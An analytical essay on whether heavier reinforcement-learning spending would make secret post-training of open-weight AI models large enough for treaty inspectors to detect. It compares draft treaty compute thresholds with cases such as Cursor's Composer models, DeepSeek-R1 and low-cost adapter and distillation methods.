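# Will heavier spending on reinforcement learning make secret post-training of AI models detectable again?

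## How post-training works and why treaty proposals watch large clusters

In recent years researchers and campaign groups have drafted several international agreements to limit the development of advanced AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that most of them work through hardware. A leading developer trains a new model on thousands of specialised chips that run together for months, and a state would struggle to hide an installation of that size. Inspectors who know where the large clusters are and what runs on them can therefore tell whether anyone is building a new frontier model.

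A state that wants a better model need not build a new one, however. Developers have published the weights of many strong models (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and no treaty can recall files that people all over the world have copied. A state could take one of these models, which the treaty allows it to hold and run, and train it further in secret. Such post-training has been far cheaper than training from scratch. Leading developers now spend much more on post-training, mainly on reinforcement learning, and if good results come to depend on that spending, a state that cheats may need a cluster large enough for inspectors to find. The question is how large a cluster a state would have to hide to improve a permitted model in secret.

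### The stages of training

A language model begins as billions of random weights. During pretraining, developers feed it a vast amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every position the model produces a probability for each possible next token, and a training program shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold a great deal of grammar, facts and patterns of argument. The resulting base model continues text but does little else on request. Given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions, because questions on the internet often come in lists.

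Developers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly published weights, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The paper contains the full text of a draft treaty and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

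Post-training is all training after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way as pretraining but uses a much smaller set of worked examples, each a request followed by the kind of answer the developer wants. Distillation trains a model on the outputs, or the output probabilities, of another model, usually a stronger one. In both methods the model learns by imitation, so someone must already have good answers.

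Reinforcement learning (RL) requires less from the developer, who needs only tasks and a way to score attempts at them. Mathematics works well because a short program can compare a final answer with the right one. For example, if the task is to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13, the program checks whether the model's answer is 9.

In one RL step the model generates, say, eight complete attempts, or rollouts, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the attempts differ. One rollout uses the fact that the remainders of the powers of 7 repeat every twelve powers, cuts the exponent from 100 to 4, works out 7^4 = 2,401 and ends on 9. Another takes the same route with a slip on the way (it has 49 leaving a remainder of 11, where the true remainder is 10) and ends on 4. Suppose that three of the eight end on 9. The scoring program gives those three a 1 and the other five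 a 0, for an average of 0.375, and subtracts the average from every score. A correct rollout now stands at +0.625 and a wrong one at −0.375. Then the training program adjusts the weights. Every token in a correct rollout becomes a little more probable in its place and every token in a wrong rollout a little less, in proportion to those numbers. In symbols, the weights move in the direction of

Σ (score of rollout i − average score) × ∇ log p(rollout i)

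where p is the probability that the model assigns to the rollout and ∇ gives the change in the weights that raises it fastest. Developers use many variants of this rule, but they all sample, score and adjust.

Nobody shows the model a solution. If all eight rollouts fail, every score equals the average and the weights don't change, so this kind of RL works only on problems the model already solves some of the time. This is one reason a strong base model would be so useful to someone cheating on a treaty.

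The step also takes a lot of arithmetic for very little feedback. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each weight in use, and training on it takes about 6 more. For a model that uses 30 billion weights per token, eight rollouts of 5,000 tokens each take roughly 10^16 FLOP and yield only eight right-or-wrong grades. A budget of 10^23 FLOP would cover about ten million such steps.

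### Why the drafts count compute

Ideally a treaty would limit what models can do. But MIRI explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that nobody knows a model's abilities until training is over, and by then a dangerous model may already exist. Developers and inspectors can, however, estimate how much arithmetic a training run will take before it begins.

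Chips also have practical advantages for inspectors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board noted in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that frontier training requires them, and that the compute it uses has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are hard to overlook, and engineers can measure what chips do. Governments can withhold chips, unlike an algorithm that someone has already copied, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler judged training compute the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve regulatory scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks.

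A compute threshold turns this into a rule. Koopmanschap and Barten define it as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors have to account for every set of chips larger than that. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent from arms control, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A number in the treaty text leaves the parties less room to argue over what counts as large.

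The argument relies heavily on pretraining, though. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) used the size of the pretraining run as a proxy for risk, but said later agreements might have to consider post-training or inference (running finished models). In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six layers of checks for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and deliberately excluded smaller ones. MIRI concedes that researchers have studied the relation between FLOP and ability fairly well for pretraining, but that much remains uncertain about post-training.

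Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, still supports verifying training compute in the near term, because a large frontier run is "a reasonably visible industrial event", but does not expect compute to remain a good proxy for ability. Post-training on a small cluster may not be such an event, so a regime built around large runs could miss it even if the regime worked as intended.

### What the proposals would forbid

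Only four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared give numerical thresholds. They are the draft by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, which designs a "pause button" for large training runs; Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building human-level general AI; and *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues. In the table, FLOP/s stands for operations per second, a measure of a cluster's speed, and the H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick for AI hardware.

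| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Separate ban on post-training above | 10^23 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Ban on clusters faster than | none | none | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Licence or monitoring for training above | 10^22 FLOP | none | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
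| Licence or monitoring for post-training | above 10^22 FLOP | none | if it raises capability | none |
| Licence or monitoring for clusters above | 16 H100s | none | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

Koopmanschap and Barten classify the 10^25 threshold in Al Ramiah and colleagues' paper as a ban, but the paper's section on thresholds describes it as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite for an initial ceiling, with closer scrutiny above it. The 10^22 threshold for post-training in the first column comes from the treaty draft itself, which defines a training run broadly enough for its general monitoring rule to cover fine-tuning and RL.

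Three of the four proposals set no separate FLOP limit on post-training. Aguirre's overall cap does cover it, since *Keep the Future Human* counts fine-tuning as part of a model's training compute. But the cap of 10^27 FLOP hardly constrains anyone, because a state that starts from DeepSeek-V3 has used only 0.3% of it and may use the rest on post-training. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for changes that make a model more capable. Under *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a ControlAI policy brief with the same licensing thresholds, developers who build on a licensed model would apply to the regulator, which would approve the application automatically unless the change brought a significant gain in capability. That may suit a company that wants to obey the law, but it does little against a state that hides its work, because an inspector who counts chips cannot see how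 much a model has improved.

Scher and colleagues treat post-training most seriously, and the articles of their draft agreement confirm the figures in the table. The summary in the body of their paper gives only the 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP thresholds, but Articles II and IV also limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The draft counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect as post-training, so a state could not escape the lower limit by calling its work a new round of pretraining. Post-training has a separate limit because many models are already in circulation. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them with open weights. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from using these models, but they think a treaty can prevent large modifications.

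The draft does not restrict runs below 10^22 FLOP. Above that line, a state must report the run in advance, hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to the training data, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who check that the run uses only methods from an approved list. A secret run therefore breaks the agreement at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which runs are banned outright. MIRI does not insist on the exact numbers. It says they err on the low side because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year.

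The hardware rule covers any group of chips with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one group if they share a site, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job over a network. Two ordinary eight-H100 servers in the same building are exactly at the limit, and a third exceeds it. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Any larger group must be in a declared facility or be moved to one. Smaller groups may stay where they are, without monitoring, as long as nobody uses them for prohibited training.

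### From FLOP to days

How much can a state do with hardware it need not declare? A total in FLOP becomes a length of time through one formula:

days = FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a real job achieves, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the format the draft uses to define its unit. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP a day and reach 10^23 FLOP in about 183 days. The same assumptions give these results for other combinations:

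| H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 183 days | 5 years | 50 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The right-hand columns show why the drafts watch large clusters. Spending 10^25 FLOP would take about fifty years on 16 chips, so a developer needs thousands of chips to do it in a practical amount of time. But a state with only 16 chips, a cluster it need not declare, can reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in half a year.

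Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favourable to the cheat, with 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit. They calculate that 10^22 FLOP would take 7.3 days and 10^24 would take two years. On the same assumptions, 10^23 would take 73 days. RL may well run slower than either calculation implies, because generating rollouts one token at a time tends to leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. But even at 20% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the 16 chips would need only a year for 10^23 FLOP.

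MIRI set the line at 16 chips partly so that a prohibited run on undeclared hardware would take too long to be practical. That reasoning holds for a new model, because the run would have to continue for two years, and MIRI adds that someone might notice it. It does not hold for post-training, where the limit is ten times lower. The other proposals set even looser limits on cluster size. Miotti and colleagues would start to require a licence at 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s, which is enough for 10^23 FLOP in a month. Aguirre's line is 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, which is enough for the same amount in three days.

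A cheat might also have more than 16 chips outside the inspectors' view. MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not monitor 16-chip clusters reliably. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed deal between the United States and China in which each side could be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were in audited sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report an estimate that China has 1.12 million frontier AI chips. If so, up to 1.5% of them, or nearly 17,000 chips, could be outside audited sites, about a thousand times as many as in the 16-chip cluster.

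None of this settles how much 10^23 FLOP of post-training improves a model, and opinions differ. One view is that frontier results will soon require so much RL that a violator will have to use a cluster that inspectors can detect. Another is that low-compute recipes, applied to strong open models, will keep small violations worthwhile however much the leading developers spend. A third is that RL's share of training compute is the wrong thing to watch. The disagreement depends on four questions: how much each increase in RL compute improves ability; how much compute a secret programme would need in total; what size of facility inspectors would notice, and whether the work must happen in one place; and whether a violation requires frontier-level general ability or only one skill.

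## The view that costly reinforcement learning will expose cheaters

Until recently, developers finished a model with a modest amount of RL after a very large pretraining run, so a state that started from a permitted base model could skip nearly all of the cost. If good results now take as much RL as pretraining, the state skips only about half of it, and the other half may be too large to hide. The argument has four premises:

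1. The abilities of frontier models now come largely from RL.
2. RL at that level uses compute on the scale of pretraining.
3. A state that wants frontier ability from a permitted base model must spend about as much on RL as the leading developers do.
4. A state cannot spend that much without a cluster large enough for inspectors to find.

If all four hold, a state that cheats must either risk discovery or accept a model well short of the frontier.

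Most of the support for this view comes from people who write about training, not treaties. SemiAnalysis, a consultancy that tracks chips and data centres, supplies evidence for premises 1 and 2. Nathan Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a lecture by the head of a non-profit for post-training research, also supplies evidence for those premises and bears on premise 3. The coding company Cursor has published results that bear on the first three. None of them argues that heavier RL would expose a treaty violation. Premise 4 rests on arithmetic like the previous section's, where 10^25 FLOP occupied 10,000 H100s for a month. Ord (2025) does connect compute spending with governance in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, arguing that the effects of heavier spending on running models depend on whether developers run them for customers or as part of training,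 as they do when they generate rollouts. That is a reason to ask where the compute goes, but it doesn't settle premises 3 and 4.

### How much ability comes from RL

OpenAI is the clearest example supporting premise 1. According to SemiAnalysis, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training and more RL compute alone. On a capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-4o scored 128 in May 2024. o1 reached 142 that December, followed by o3 at 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5 at 150 in August. GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI enlarged pretraining instead, scored 137. Some of the difference arises because o1 and its successors write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but RL taught them to reason that way.

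Epoch AI also finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and RL. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months after the acceleration began. Some developers also relied less heavily on RL than OpenAI did. SemiAnalysis credits larger pretraining runs with significant gains at Anthropic, xAI and especially Google.

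It is also somewhat unclear what RL adds. Chen, Cheang and Patel write in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (2026) that RL elicits coding ability from pretrained models, which suggests that much of the ability is already there. Some researchers go further and argue that RL mainly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, RL should raise a model's average score but do little for its best result over many attempts at the same problem. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which both rose together, so RL seems to have enabled the model to find new solutions, at least in that run.

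The same team measured how much the base model contributes. It gave a small open model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each version through an identical RL run. The better a version predicted code after pretraining, the more reward it earned in RL. Premise 1 therefore holds if "largely" allows for the base model's contribution. But a cheating state gets the base model for free, so the argument depends on RL being the expensive part.

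### What developers have spent on RL

In April 2025 OpenAI said that it had used about ten times as much compute for o3's RL as for o1's. If RL started from a low level, it could still be a small share of training compute after that increase. Two months later, in the SemiAnalysis report *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and Kourabi (2025) wrote that developers were generally spending little on RL compared with pretraining.

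xAI reported a much larger share in July 2025. It said that it had run RL for its model Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and a chart at the launch showed the two stages using roughly equal compute. DeepSeek spent far less. In December 2025 it disclosed that the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining. V3.2 descends from DeepSeek-V3, whose training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so its post-training took upwards of 3 × 10^23. That is three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do it in nine days.

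The main figure for 2026 is a SemiAnalysis estimate, which Lambert reproduces, of how OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute is divided. Pretraining falls from 67% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. These numbers come from a consultancy, not from the two companies. They also cover everything the companies run, so they don't show RL's share of the compute for any one model. A company's post-training compute presumably includes experiments, abandoned runs and work on models that are never released.

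Figures from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing fit an estimate that pretraining and post-training together take about 60% of all compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of this went on research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone on serving customers. But the total for research and development doesn't show how much was spent on RL.

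Spending on pretraining can rise even as its share of the total falls. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. If total spending grew three- to fourfold a year from early 2024 to late 2026, it rose 20- to 45-fold over the period. Spending on pretraining would then have grown two to five times, and spending on post-training and RL 225 to 500 times. Premise 2 looks right for OpenAI and Anthropic, and may even be an understatement.

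### Cursor's Composer models

OpenAI and Anthropic train their own base models, whereas a state that cheats in this way would start from someone else's. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, built its Composer series of coding models by further training someone else's pretrained model. This is the closest public parallel to a third party improving an open base model, although Cursor had no need to hide its work and wanted to improve only coding.

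Cursor used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 as for the first Composer. According to Digital Applied, a marketing agency that writes about AI products, Cursor kept the same pretrained model and used more compute for post-training than had been used to pretrain it.

Composer 2 had a new and stronger base. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 from several candidates. Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot with 1.04 trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. Cursor first continued the pretraining on a data mix dominated by code, then ran RL on tasks that imitated real sessions with its tool. MIRI's draft would count all of this as post-training. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a test that Cursor draws from its own engineers' work. The median solution in that test changes 181 lines of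 code, against 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, calls the score a 37% improvement on Composer 1.5, which implies that the older model scored about 45. Cursor changed the base and the training recipe at the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from Kimi K2.5.

Composer 2.5 allows a cleaner comparison with its predecessor, because Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says both started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor created 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one type, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it until the original tests pass. The score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of repairs to real software, rose from 73.7% to 79.8%. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* describes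 this as level with the Anthropic and OpenAI models in its title. Outside testers broadly agreed. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and first on a set of especially hard software tasks.

According to The Decoder, Cursor said that 85% of the compute budget went to its additional training and RL. The other 15% is presumably Moonshot's original training, which would mean Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as Moonshot. Moonshot says it trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and K2.5 on about 15 trillion more. At 6 FLOP per active weight per token, Moonshot's training comes to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and Cursor's to around 3.3 × 10^25. The estimate for Cursor is rough and would halve if its percentage left out the second round of Moonshot's training. Even so, it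 is hundreds of times the limit in MIRI's draft. At 40% utilisation, that much training would take more than three months on 10,000 H100s, and over 150 years on the 16 chips a state need not declare.

Cursor wanted still more compute. It wrote that each increase had produced a meaningfully more capable model and that it had been "bottlenecked by compute". It then joined forces with SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor (2026) in August. With access to SpaceX's chips, Cursor stopped relying on an open base model and announced a much larger one that it would train from scratch with ten times the total compute. In June, the Chinese report *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (机器之心, 2026) put the pretraining at more than 100,000 GPUs. A state that made the same choice would need the kind of installation that proposed treaties would monitor.

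### Where the compute goes

Grading a short mathematics problem as right or wrong costs little. Developers have moved on from such problems partly because a model stops learning from them. If all eight rollouts on a problem succeed, or all eight fail, the weights don't change. Cursor found that Composer came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run.

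Harder tasks usually take longer. Microsoft AI published a chart of the median rollout length for each type of task, based on a million rollouts from one day of a production run, and Lambert reproduces it. A turn is one action by the model, such as running a command, and the result it gets back.

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
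| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Lambert thinks the long rollouts probably run to millions of tokens each, and Cursor mentions hundreds of thousands. The example in the previous section used 5,000. With a million tokens per rollout, the same RL step (eight rollouts from a model that uses 30 billion weights per token) takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, 200 times as much as before, but still yields only eight grades. A budget of 10^23 FLOP would then cover about 50,000 steps instead of ten million.

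For part of the 93 minutes, the model waits for software to compile or tests to run, without using the AI chips. Patel and Kourabi note that most of these practice environments run on servers with ordinary processors. A developer can use the AI chips for other rollouts in the meantime, but that takes a lot of engineering. To do this, Cursor built a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxed coding environments.

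Grading rollouts also takes compute. A program can check a number, but for an essay or a medical answer, developers have another model judge the rollout against a list of criteria. If the judge uses as many weights as the model in training and reads the whole rollout once, it adds about 2 FLOP per weight per token to the 8 that generation and training already take, an increase of a quarter. Judges that reason at length before grading use more compute.

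Long contexts also make chips less efficient. While a model generates text, it stores results for every earlier token in the rollout, and these fill the chip's memory. As rollouts grow, fewer fit on a chip at once and more of its arithmetic capacity sits idle, so a given number of FLOP takes more chips or more time. Lambert also lists the overhead of monitoring models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which OpenAI has put at about 20% of the inference compute it monitors. A secret programme could skip this monitoring.

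### Whether a cheat must spend as much

Premise 3 is the weakest, because the argument depends on how much a follower must spend, and the spending figures show only how much leading developers and one well-funded follower chose to spend.

Lambert's expert judgement comes closest to supporting the premise. In the November 2026 lecture, Lambert said that complete frontier post-training is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires, and compared the situation with pretraining at the start of 2023. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) adds that post-training was still a fairly light task a year and a half earlier and has since become the main driver of progress at the frontier. But the lecture is about open research, and Lambert calls the problem solvable with a lot of funding and commitment, which a state may well have. Lambert's claim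 is also about complete post-training, which covers every use a frontier developer's customers might have, and a state may be content with part of that. Lambert also expects efficient models with post-training for specialised domains to become a core offering of the open-model economy, which suggests that some useful post-training will remain within reach.

A company's budget is also a poor guide to the minimum cost of a result. Developers spend on RL as long as it improves their models more than spending the same money elsewhere would, and their budgets have been growing three- or fourfold a year. Because they compete with one another, a small lead can justify a very large expense. If each tenfold increase in RL compute brings a similar gain, a follower who uses a tenth of the leader's compute gives up one such gain and saves 90% of the cost.

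Leading developers also pay to find out what works. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs took only a small share of research compute at all three. A follower has to run some of its own experiments but can learn from other people's. Cursor, for example, has explained which parts of a standard RL method it removed and why. A state could also start from an open model that has already been through RL, such as those published by DeepSeek and Moonshot, and get the results of that RL without paying for it.

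DeepSeek-V3.2 is a useful test because DeepSeek disclosed spending only a little over a tenth as much on post-training as on pretraining. For Grok 4, xAI spent about as much on RL as on pretraining, and its pretraining run was far larger. On Epoch AI's index, Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025 and V3.2 scored 144.6 that December, with overlapping margins of error. V3.2 also beat the score that o1 had reached a year earlier. The comparison favors DeepSeek, which came later and could draw on everything published in the meantime, but a cheat would have the same advantage. The scores suggest that a follower who accepts a delay of several months to a year can spend much less than the leader did.

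By contrast, Cursor's experience is the best evidence for premise 3. The company paid for its own compute and advertised its low prices, so it had good reason to avoid waste. Yet it appears to have used several times as much compute as its base model's pretraining took, to match the leading models in coding alone. Cursor was competing with the newest models, however, and a state might be satisfied with the same result some years later. If the threefold yearly fall in compute needs that MIRI cites also held for post-training, the compute needed to match Composer 2.5 would fall from 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to MIRI's limit of 10^23 in a little over five years.

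A state might match Cursor's spending without being exposed, which is a problem for premise 4. The audit standard in *Introducing Plan A* could leave nearly 17,000 Chinese chips outside audited sites. If those chips were as fast as H100s and achieved 40% utilisation, they could perform 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in about two months. They would not all have to be in one building, since Cursor's RL pipeline spanned several regions.

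Premise 3 would have better support if a capable team started from the same open base model, tried to reach the same scores with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute and a year or two of published research to draw on, and fell clearly short.

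## The view that cheap recipes keep small violations effective

Nobody has published exactly that test, but several teams have tried something close to it, and most got better results than expected for their budgets. Their results are the main evidence for the opposite view, that a state can gain a lot from post-training on hardware too small for inspectors to find.

Proponents argue that a cheat can start from a permitted base model without paying for pretraining, because whoever released the model has already done so. Researchers then publish methods that make such a model much more capable with a small fraction of the compute that pretraining took. Each new open release also gives the cheat a better starting point.

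### DeepSeek-R1 and s1

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, about five weeks after the version of OpenAI's o1 it used for comparison. DeepSeek started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and ran RL on problems with checkable answers, grading only the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained R1 with further rounds of fine-tuning and RL.

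R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on AIME 2024 (79.8% to 79.2%) and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (65.9% to 63.4%). o1 did better on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%) and much better on factual recall (47.0% to 30.1%).

A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the training took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek used 512 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips, for about 12 days in total. The figure leaves out DeepSeek's trial runs on older chips with a smaller model. It also leaves out pretraining, which cost about $5.6 million according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs accounted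 for between 10% and 23% of research compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same proportion applied to R1, all the research behind it would have cost between $1.3 million and $3 million.

Denain and Wu also assume that RL uses only 5% to 20% of a chip's theoretical speed. On that assumption, R1's post-training took between 2.6 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, which is at or below the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The same number of GPU-hours would occupy 16 chips for just over a year.

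DeepSeek then used R1 to teach small open models, fine-tuning them on about 800,000 worked examples, most of them R1-style reasoning. One of these models, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 69.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens and DeepSeek went through them two or three times, so fine-tuning this model took roughly 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in two days.

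Imitation may need far fewer examples than that. In early 2025 a Stanford-led team built s1 by fine-tuning an open 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 problems, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, an amount of hardware that need not be declared under MIRI's draft. s1 scored about 57% on AIME 2024, well behind R1 and o1.

### Low-rank adapters

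A year on 16 chips is too optimistic for R1, because the model would not fit in their memory. Ordinary training stores around 16 bytes for each weight (the weight itself, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages), so a model with 671 billion weights needs more than 10,000 gigabytes, while sixteen H100s have 1,280.

A low-rank adapter, often called LoRA, gets round this. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction alongside them. In place of a weight matrix W with 7,168 rows and columns, the model uses

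W + BA

where B has 7,168 rows and, say, 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 7,168 columns. W contains 51 million weights. B and A together contain about 459,000, and training changes only those. The frozen weights can sit in memory at one byte each, so 671 billion of them take 671 gigabytes and fit on 16 H100s with some room left for rollouts.

Adapters reduce memory use much more than computation. The model still uses all its active weights to generate each rollout, and the training step has to pass through them too. Someone cheating with an adapter therefore needs fewer chips at once, but nearly as many FLOP in total.

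RL suits adapters because it supplies little information. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit, and a small adapter can easily hold a million bits. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three open base models with four versions of them trained with RL. Each RL version's top-ranked token differed from its base model's at only 1% to 4% of positions. In every case, an adapter with less than 0.5% as many weights as the model, trained on the RL version's output for 100 problems, reproduced that version's scores on two mathematics tests. The paper also cites work in which RL on an adapter alone matched RL on all the weights.

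They then tried to do without the RL loop, using a method called ReasonMaxxer. The base model attempts 150 mathematics problems 20 times each, and the researchers keep 50 that it solves only some of the time. They train an adapter on the graded attempts with much the same rule as RL, but only at positions where the base model was unsure what to write next. For a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, this cost $25 and raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 35.3% to 44.0%. A version of the same model trained with an estimated $103,000 of RL averaged 43.6%.

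So far, ReasonMaxxer has matched only weak RL, at an apparent saving of more than 99.9%. The $25 model got 11.7% on AIME 2024, where R1 had scored 79.8% sixteen months earlier. The RL models in the comparison may not have been at their best. One of them, after an estimated $4,600 of training, did worse on AIME than its base model.

### On-policy distillation

Fine-tuning on a teacher's examples has a known weakness. The student sees only the situations that its teacher gets into, so when it makes a mistake of its own, it has never seen how to recover. In on-policy distillation the student writes the attempt and the teacher scores every token of it. The score of a token is

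log p(teacher) − log p(student)

where each p is the probability that the model in question gives to that token.

In the first section's example, one rollout went wrong when the model wrote that 49 leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 13. RL makes every token of that rollout less likely, including the correct steps before the error. A teacher model could instead score each token, without generating any text itself. If the student gave "11" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token scores log(0.01/0.4), or about −3.7. Tokens on which the two models agree score close to zero, so training corrects the error and leaves the rest alone.

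Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduces a comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team started with a model with 8 billion weights that had already learned from a larger model's examples and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company in San Francisco, ran its own version. It fine-tuned a Qwen base model of the same size to 60%, then raised it to 70% using 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP of on-policy distillation. The total, including the fine-tuning and the compute to write its examples, is about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. That is two and a half days on 16 H100s, and a seventh of the level at which MIRI's draft requires a state to report a run.

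None of these figures include the cost of making the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab mentions in a note that its teacher was actually Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the base model it was training. The experiment shows how cheaply a developer can transfer an ability from one model to another, but a state that ran it would end up with roughly the same model that anyone could already download.

### Better models to start from

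INTELLECT-3 is a more useful precedent, because its makers improved on what was available. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, an open base model from Z.ai with 106 billion weights, and then ran RL on up to 512 H200s. The resulting model scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 and 88.0% on AIME 2025. On LiveCodeBench it scored 69.3%, beating Z.ai's post-trained version of the same base by 8%.

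It did not reach the frontier. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 95.0% on AIME 2025 and 90.7% on LiveCodeBench. An outside company therefore came within seven points of the leader on the mathematics test and within about twenty on the programming test.

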